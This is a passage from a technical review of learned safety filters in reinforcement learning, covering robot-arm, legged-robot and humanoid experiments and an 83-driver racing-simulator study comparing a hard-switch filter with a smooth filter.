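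Neither filter meets the theorem's conditions. The value-based filter allows some unsafe actions. The rollout-based filter blocks any action after which the learned fallback can't stop the car within 100 steps, even if a better fallback could avoid a failure. The experiment therefore shows that an imperfect filter can be used without lowering the return on these two tasks. Because the policies were compared only with other learned policies, we can't tell whether they reached the best possible safe return.

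### Which action to record after an override

A learning algorithm records each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. After an override, it could record either the action the task policy proposed or the one the fallback executed. *Recovery RL* trains the task policy on the proposed action.

Suppose the task policy proposes to accelerate toward the wall and the fallback brakes. If braking is recorded as the action, the algorithm learns nothing about what happens when the policy proposes to accelerate, and the policy may keep proposing it. If the proposed acceleration is recorded instead, the algorithm learns that this proposal leads to the reward and next state of braking. Recording the proposal is also correct when the filter counts as part of the environment, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues do this too. The executed action could be stored in a second record if the filter would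 have accepted it as a proposal.

In *Recovery RL*, the safety critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations and then continue to learn alongside the task policy. In six simulated tasks, the method traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best of five earlier methods. On a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times more efficient. The earlier methods trained one policy for both the task and safety, so these results compare whole designs and give little evidence about the effect of the recording choice alone.

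### When many proposals lead to one action

Recording the proposed action creates another difficulty, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. Different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action and therefore earn the same reward. The task critic, which estimates the return of each proposal, learns to score them equally. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of these scores, which is zero across these proposals.

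When the car is travelling at 10 m/s with V = 0.5 m, the exact filter rejects any braking below about 2.47 m/s² and brakes at the full 5 m/s² instead. Accelerating, coasting and braking at 2 m/s² therefore all have the same result. Braking at 3 m/s² would pass the filter and lose less speed, but the scores of the rejected actions don't indicate this.

Markgraf and colleagues study filters that execute the closest safe action. These remove only the part of the slope that points straight towards the safe actions, because moving a proposal parallel to their boundary still changes what the machine does. A hard switch removes the slope in every direction, since every rejected proposal produces the same fallback action. (AutoSafe's blend avoids this wherever the task policy keeps a share of the executed action.)

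Markgraf and colleagues prove that aliasing doesn't change the best achievable return, whether training treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy, with gradients computed through it. An algorithm can still stop short of this optimum. In an example with a quadrotor in one fixed state, they updated a deterministic policy (one that always proposes the same action in a given state) 50 times. It still proposed an unsafe action, and the closest safe action was not the best one.

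Random exploration helps because some proposals land among the accepted actions and show that these earn more. An imprecise critic can also help, because a network's errors may give the policy a slope to follow where accurate scores would be flat.

Markgraf and colleagues then trained policies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. They used TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, and A2C, which learns a stochastic one. With TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment caused no convergence problems, but several runs that computed gradients through the filter failed to converge. A2C gave the same results either way, as another of their proofs predicts.

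The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which gives the critic a slope again. With A2C, the penalty raised the final return significantly on the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly on the energy task, but lowered it slightly on the obstacle task, where the best safe route passes close to the obstacles. The reported gains are for the best of four penalty weights. The penalty also changes the objective, so the shared-optimum result no longer applies to the original task.

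These results indicate that aliasing can change where training ends in practice, even though the theoretical optimum stays the same. They can't show whether a policy is permanently stuck or needs much more training.

Hard switching can hold up learning on some tasks, but not on all. It could leave Wang, Yuan and Ren's robot stuck in front of obstacles, and it stalled progress in part of AutoSafe's cart-pole comparison. The value-based filter in Safety Gymnasium was also a hard switch, yet policies trained with it matched the return of unfiltered SAC.

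### Learning to win with the filter in place

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested whether a policy has to train under the filter or whether the filter can be added after training. Two simulated four-legged robots play a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, each trying to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

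Safety to Competence (S2C) works in two stages. The first trains a safety critic and a fallback against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The second trains the task policies with this filter fixed in the simulator and no penalty for overrides. When the critic rejects an action, the filter searches for the closest action that passes and uses the fallback only if the search fails. This design is smoother than a pure switch, and fewer proposals produce identical results.

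Wu and colleagues extend the optimality theorem to such games. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. They prove that with perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies. If a player had a better safe policy, it could have proposed that policy's actions in the filtered game, and the filter would have left them unchanged. The result doesn't cover opponents that are willing to break the safety rules.

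The comparison included four other training methods, each tested both without a filter and with S2C's filter added after training. A second version of the game has one attacker and one defender. Each cell gives the share of games won, then the share without a safety violation.

| Training method | Touchdown game, no filter | Touchdown game, filter added later | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added later |
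|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0%; 84.2% | 51.3%; 87.6% | 68.1%; 69.7% | 46.0%; 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8%; 75.9% | 53.5%; 89.2% | 51.4%; 68.9% | 41.6%; 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6%; 65.3% | 40.5%; 84.3% | 22.3%; 46.9% | 30.6%; 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2%; 69.1% | 44.6%; 91.5% | 63.0%; 67.6% | 49.5%; 75.7% |

S2C won 76.5% of its touchdown games, and 90.0% of the games were free of violations. In the attack and defence game, it won 77.5%, and 87.9% were free of violations. Adding the filter after training made every other method safer in the touchdown game and changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack and defence game, it lowered three of the four win rates. The policy whose training episodes ended at a violation became no safer, and its win rate fell by 22 percentage points.

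Wu and colleagues explain that the other policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing unsafe actions, which the filter often overrode. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the filter intervened. The higher win rate shows that training under the filter helped the robot play, but it doesn't measure how much the robot learned to avoid overrides.

They also tested the attack and defence game on a real robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. As attacker, S2C scored in seven trials and avoided violations in eight. As defender, it held out until time ran out in seven and avoided violations in nine. The best of the other methods scored in five and held out in six. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance. The other methods ran without a filter, so the hardware trials don't separate the benefit of training under the filter from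 the benefit of having one.

### Learning the filter and the policy together

S2C finishes its filter before it trains the task policy, whereas *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains both in the same run. The *FAITH* filter is a network that adds a correction to the proposed action. It learns to keep the correction small while avoiding actions the safety critic scores below a margin, and the weight on safety grows during training. A backup policy helps train the critic but never takes control after training. The task policy learns from the task reward alone, and the filter is held fixed during each task-policy update.

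If no action passes the critic's test, the same network moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. A projection onto the safe actions would have no solution in that case. Zhang and colleagues apply the optimality theorem to a perfect version of their filter and state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the learned filter.

The experiments compare variants of the design on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point mass must stay within one metre of the centre, but its reward is highest two metres out. The second is a Safety Gymnasium circle task. Each table cell gives the average return, then the share of runs that stayed safe, counting only runs that started where safety was possible.

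| Version | Point mass | Circle task |
|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −220.6; 100% | 19.2; 100% |
| New task policy trained under FAITH's finished filter | −221.1; 99.98% | 18.5; 100% |
| Task policy not trained through the filter | −230.5; 97.5% | 9.0; 98.4% |
| No runs by the backup policy in the training data | −221.6; 83.9% | 18.2; 97.7% |
| A quarter of the final weight on safety | −208.2; 0.01% | 19.0; 95.3% |

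Training the task policy without the filter's effects halved the return on the circle task, which agrees with the S2C comparison. Training the task policy and the filter together mattered less, since a new policy trained under the finished filter did almost as well, although that filter had already learned from the data of the joint run. Data from the backup policy's runs mattered for safety, probably because without it the critic had to evaluate actions that were rare in its training data.

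The last row shows the second failure of the proof in practice. On the point mass, the analytically optimal safe controller earns −219.4. The version with the weaker filter earned more, and almost none of its runs were safe.

All these results come from three training runs per version. For each run, Zhang and colleagues kept the safest of three late checkpoints, which biases the safety rates upward.

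They also trained a simulated humanoid with 29 joints to walk while keeping every part of its body out of protected areas. Without a filter, it succeeded in 80.4% of 4,096 runs. With FAITH, it failed in about two runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A hand-designed filter based on a simplified model of the robot did nearly as well, with the same return and about 12 failures, even though the task policy had been trained without that filter.

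In runs that began with a push, FAITH kept the robot out of the protected areas 85.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the most cautious hand-designed filter. Its return was about 30% lower because it had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. Falling did not count as a failure in this test. On a real humanoid, the controller recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, but Zhang and colleagues give no failure rates for these demonstrations.

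## Trials on robots and with human drivers

Trials with robots and people test conditions that most simulations leave out. A real robot has noisy sensors and keeps moving while the filter computes, and people notice an override and react to it. Each run takes time and can damage equipment, so many trials have only 15 to 50 runs per method. Nobody can compute the exact safety value for a soft bag or a racing car in traffic, so researchers can't check whether each override was necessary.

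### A robot arm and an open bag of sweets

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested a learned switch on a robot arm that had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They had no formula for the failure distance, because the cameras can't see the sweets inside the bag and an accurate model of the bag would be extremely difficult to write. They built the filter from recorded runs instead:

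1. They recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled sweets in another 150. They trained a world model on all these runs.
2. They labelled by hand the images that showed a failure. A classifier learned to give these images a negative score and safe images a positive one.
3. They trained the safety critic and the fallback inside the world model, with the classifier's score as the failure distance. This step needed no further spills on the real robot.

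The classifier's training adds a penalty of max(0, δ − s) for each safe image and max(0, δ + s) for each failure, where s is the score and δ is a positive constant. The total penalty is zero once every safe image scores at least δ and every failure scores at most −δ. The training doesn't require a steady bag to score higher than one that is about to tip, so the score is not a physical distance.

The filter runs 15 times a second. It uses the world model to predict the compressed description of the images that would follow the task policy's action, and accepts the action if the learned value of that description is above 0.3. Otherwise, the fallback acts. Nakamura and colleagues note that zero is the correct threshold in theory, but designers often choose a higher one to allow for numerical errors and delay.

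A higher threshold also counteracts the discount. If safe images score exactly 1 and failures −1, as in the earlier example, and γ = 0.98, a threshold of zero gives 34 steps of warning, or 2.3 s at this filter's rate. A threshold of 0.3 gives 51 steps, or 3.4 s. With these ideal scores, the higher threshold causes no needless overrides, because every state from which the arm can still avoid a spill has a value of 1. Real scores are less clear-cut, so a higher threshold may also reject safe actions.

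To create a repeatable hazard, Nakamura and colleagues trained a weak task policy on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. They sealed the opening from the inside during these demonstrations, so nothing fell out. They trained a strong policy on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag safely by the middle.

| Task policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with the filter |
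|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The spills were also smaller with the filter. Without it, the weak policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, three of the four spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag.

If the filter had no effect, a difference as large as 11 spills against 4 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The filter therefore probably helped, but there were too few runs to estimate precisely how often it fails. Four spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true spill rate from about 8% to 55%.

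Nakamura and colleagues conclude from the strong policy's runs that the filter is not overly conservative. But this policy rarely came close to a spill, so its runs don't show how many safe actions the filter rejects near the boundary. The counts also exclude runs where the arm failed to grasp the bag, so they would miss any grasp the filter prevented.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) provides some evidence of this drawback on the same kind of task. It compares a least-restrictive switch with a smoother filter that uses the same learned value. When the experimenters played a sequence of commands that always spilled the bag, the switch allowed the least lifting and hardly any movement along the table. They then tested a learned task policy from three starting positions, with 20 runs each. All the filters prevented spills, but the switch interfered with the task,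 and the smoother filter more often let the policy complete it safely. From one starting position, however, the smoother filter sometimes took the arm into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle.

### What the bag filter could not predict

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a recorded unsafe run with unfamiliar bags. The filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, the fallback took over before the spill but could not prevent it.

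They suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model could not predict how a stiffer bag would move. The learned value would then be too high, and the handover would come too late. A margin calibrated on Skittles bags would offer no assurance for the M&M's runs, because they come from a different source.

They measured the critic's errors directly in a simpler simulation, where a car drove at constant speed around one obstacle and the exact value could be computed on a grid. Their image-based filter labelled 1.4% of unsafe states safe and 2.7% of safe states unsafe. The fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter also labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

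In another simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The latent filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. SQRL, the method used for comparison, has a critic that predicts the probability of a failure. Lowering SQRL's risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced failures only from 28% to 22%, but raised the share of runs that ended safely without finishing the task from 4% to 70%.

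The bag filter protects only against the kind of failure its classifier has learned, and a new kind requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this limit by making an image of the failure an input to the value function and the fallback, so the user can choose a different image while the robot is in use.

### Correcting a policy before it fails

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) developed a filter for robot arms that learn tasks from demonstrations. Its failure distance combines three scores: whether the camera can see the object, how closely the scene resembles the demonstrations, and how well the gripper lines up for a grasp. A small network adjusts the weight of each score as the task proceeds. For example, visibility matters during the approach but not during the grasp, when the gripper has to block the view.

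TAIL-Safe's critic estimates the lowest combined score the robot will reach if it takes the proposed action and then continues with the task policy, whereas the safety critic in the earlier sections assumes the safest possible actions afterwards. TAIL-Safe is therefore not least-restrictive, because it intervenes when the task policy is heading for failure, even if there is plenty of time to prevent it. For the braking car, a task policy that always coasts would trigger the filter 40 m from the wall, although the car could safely coast for another 30 m.

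TAIL-Safe corrects the proposed action without a separate fallback network. It changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest, and stops when the score reaches zero or after ten steps. It takes 2.3 steps on average. This resembles the smooth filters' small corrections more than a complete handover. When a person controls the arm remotely, however, the filter locks the control device and steers the arm back to safety.

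Ahmed and Begum trained the critic in a virtual copy of the workspace made from 100 photographs. They then ran 50 trials per condition on a real robot arm, with objects moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30°. Without the filter, the task policy succeeded in about 25% of runs (not exactly, since that would be 12.5 runs) when picking a sweet from a cluttered table and in 20% when moving an object to a bowl. With the filter, every run succeeded, and the filter intervened less than once per run on average.

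Fifty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. A run counted as failed if the arm did not complete the task, so the results measure reliability more than safety. Ahmed and Begum warn that the critic's predictions become unreliable when objects move or turn further than in training. The virtual copy had also predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures they saw on the real arm.

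TAIL-Safe's filter needs a critic that can guide it towards safe actions as well as detect unsafe ones. A simpler critic, trained only to classify recorded steps as safe or unsafe, detected unsafe steps almost as well as TAIL-Safe's. But its score was nearly flat across the unsafe region, so it gave the filter little information about how to correct an action. Following its slope produced an action that a reference critic rated safe in only 6.9% of cases, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. This comparison used recorded data and did not run the corrected actions on the arm.

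### Delay

If a car coasts toward a wall at 10 m/s and the filter's information is 0.1 s old, the car is 1 m closer to the wall than that information indicates. The filter therefore computes a V that is 1 m too high, and the trigger margin has to cover this error as well as the critic's.

Simulations can hide the effects of slow computation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* reports that switching directly to the fallback takes about 43 ms per step, just within its 50 ms control period. Finding the safe action closest to the task policy's proposal takes about 220 ms. The simulator waits for the action, so this delay doesn't affect the results. On a real robot, the designers would have to switch directly or speed up the search.

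In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one critic and one fallback for several two-armed robots and used a hard switch. They tested the system only in simulation and name hardware trials as future work. The filter takes 73 ms per step, but the simulated robots need a command every 40 ms. A real robot using the same processor would have to run more slowly or act on outdated filter results.

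In simulation, CrossSafe reduced the share of runs with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on the robots it had trained on. Task success fell from 32.2% to 23.7%, and the fallback was in control for 13.2% of steps. On robots left out of the filter's training, the collision rate fell to 49.8% on average, but it rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on one of them, the Piper arm.

The real-arm version of TAIL-Safe handles delay by processing images ten times a second and reusing the results between updates. Each check then takes 2.8 ms, and the arm can follow 20 commands a second. However, the scores may be based on the scene as it was up to two commands earlier.

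Delay matters more for a legged robot, which can fall before the next image arrives. *Agile but Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a learned switch so that a legged robot could move fast without collisions. More recently, Zhang and colleagues ran FAITH on a humanoid that scanned its surroundings with a laser (LiDAR) ten times a second and updated its joints 50 times a second. At 1 m/s, a robot travels 10 cm between scans. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how sensor noise or delay affected safety. Neither FAITH nor the filter that Wu and colleagues used on a four-legged robot is a pure switch, so neither trial tested hard switching by itself.

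### A study with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested how people respond to a hard switch and to a smooth filter. Drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to race a BMW GT3 against one slower car on the Silverstone circuit in *Assetto Corsa*, a detailed racing simulator. Both filters used the same learned critic and fallback. The hard switch used the state test with a margin of zero, and the smooth filter was the blending filter described earlier, with β = 0.7.

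The participants were staff and students at one university and received no payment. Oh and colleagues divided them into groups with similar driving experience. Twenty-nine drove with the smooth filter, 29 with the hard switch and 25 without a filter. Most participants had driven real cars but had never raced.

Every participant drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's filter, if it had one, and another five minutes without help. Before the second session, all participants were told that an AI might help them, including the group that received no help. This made differences between the groups less likely to result from participants believing they were being helped.

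The study measured safety by counting how often a car left the track and how often it hit the other car. It divided the number of collisions by the time the two cars spent within 3 m of each other, because cars can collide only at close range. After each session, participants rated their confidence, control, smoothness and satisfaction on a five-point scale. Each topic had one positive and one negative statement. For control, for example, one statement was about feeling in control and the other was about noticing that the car did not do what the driver wanted.

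Oh and colleagues first used an analysis of variance to test whether the groups' results changed differently between sessions. Where the changes differed, they compared the groups within each session using Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of pairs compared. They called a difference significant if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The table gives the results for the ten-minute session.

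| Measure | Smooth filter against hard switch | Smooth filter against no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | no significant difference | significantly less often |
| Collisions | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| All failures | no significant difference | significantly fewer |
| Confidence | no significant difference | significantly higher |
| Sense of control | significantly higher | no significant difference |
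| Sense of smoothness | significantly higher | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |
| Jerk | significantly lower | no significant difference |

Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures. Oh and colleagues conclude that this filter is at least as robust as the hard switch, but the test does not establish this, because a study of this size can easily miss a real difference when both groups have few failures. The paper shows the failure rates and ratings only in charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

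They suggest two reasons why neither filter clearly reduced collisions. First, training treated the other car as part of the surroundings rather than as an opponent trying to cause a crash, because a filter trained against such an opponent would never let a driver overtake. Second, drivers without a filter often overtook too fast and left the track before they could hit anything, which kept their number of collisions low.

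Participants with the smooth filter also rated it more trustworthy and competent than the group without a filter rated its imaginary assistant. Participants rated the hard switch significantly less predictable than no filter, but this result is weak because answers to the two statements about predictability hardly agreed.

### Why the less restrictive filter felt more controlling

The hard switch intervened for 19.7% of the driving time and the smooth filter for 30.3%, yet drivers with the hard switch felt less in control. Their ratings also fell from the first session, when they had no filter, to the second.

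The size of the corrections helps explain this. Oh and colleagues measured the distance between the driver's steering, throttle and brake commands and those the car executed. It averaged 0.184 with the smooth filter and 0.305 with the hard switch. The paper does not make clear whether these averages include time without an intervention. If they don't, the smooth filter's corrections were about 40% smaller than the hard switch's. If they do, dividing each average by the corresponding share of time with an intervention gives 0.61 and 1.55, which makes the smooth filter's corrections about 60% smaller.

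A least-restrictive filter intervenes in as few situations as possible, but a driver's sense of control also depends on what happens during an intervention. When the hard switch takes over, the driver's steering and pedal inputs have no effect until control returns. With the smooth filter, the driver's commands usually still influence the car, and corrections build up gradually, as in the earlier braking example.

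A gradual correction probably also works as a warning, because the driver can feel the filter begin to brake and respond before the correction becomes large. The hard switch gives no such warning, and the driver can't see the boundary at which it acts. The hard switch's fallback was also trained without any reward for smooth control. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* raises the same objection to sudden interventions for a robot hand, where no driver is involved.

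The study doesn't isolate abruptness as the cause, because the smooth filter also starts acting earlier. A hard switch with a larger margin or a release margin might have received better ratings. Arrows on the screen also showed the size of each correction, so drivers with the hard switch both felt and saw larger overrides. Every failure returned the car to the track at a standstill, so satisfaction may partly reflect how often this happened.

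### From the simulator to a real car

The simulator had no moving seat, so drivers could not feel braking or sideways forces, and the questionnaire covered smoothness instead of comfort. In a real car, sudden full braking would throw the driver forward, which could make the hard switch feel even worse. The smooth filter's frequent small corrections could also become more noticeable. The study can't show which effect would be stronger.

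A crash in the simulator only delays drivers by a few seconds, so they may take risks there that they would avoid on a road. This is useful for testing a filter because it produces many dangerous situations, but the intervention rates of 20% and 30% are therefore weak evidence of how often a filter would intervene in ordinary driving.

The conditions were also easier for the filters than those on a real track. The filters received speed, tyre slip and the position of the other car directly from the simulator. The road was dry, there was no wind and the tyres did not wear. Oh and colleagues trained and tested the filters on the same circuit with the same car, so the study has no test of unfamiliar conditions like the one with the M&M's bag.

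Ten minutes is also too short to show how drivers adapt. In the last session, without the filters, both groups that had used one drove slower laps than before and were slightly slower than the group that had never had one. The differences between groups were not significant, but Oh and colleagues see the slower laps as a possible sign that drivers had begun to rely on the filter. A driver who brakes later because they expect the filter to help takes the car closer to the boundary, where an error in the critic matters most.

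Training would be the largest obstacle to using this method in a real car. The critic and the fallback were trained on 12.8 million steps, or about 119 hours of driving at 30 steps a second. Many episodes deliberately began in dangerous states, and each failure ended with an automatic reset. Nobody could collect such data in a real car, so the networks would have to be trained in a simulator and then transferred. As in the humanoid experiments, the transfer could make the critic much less reliable.
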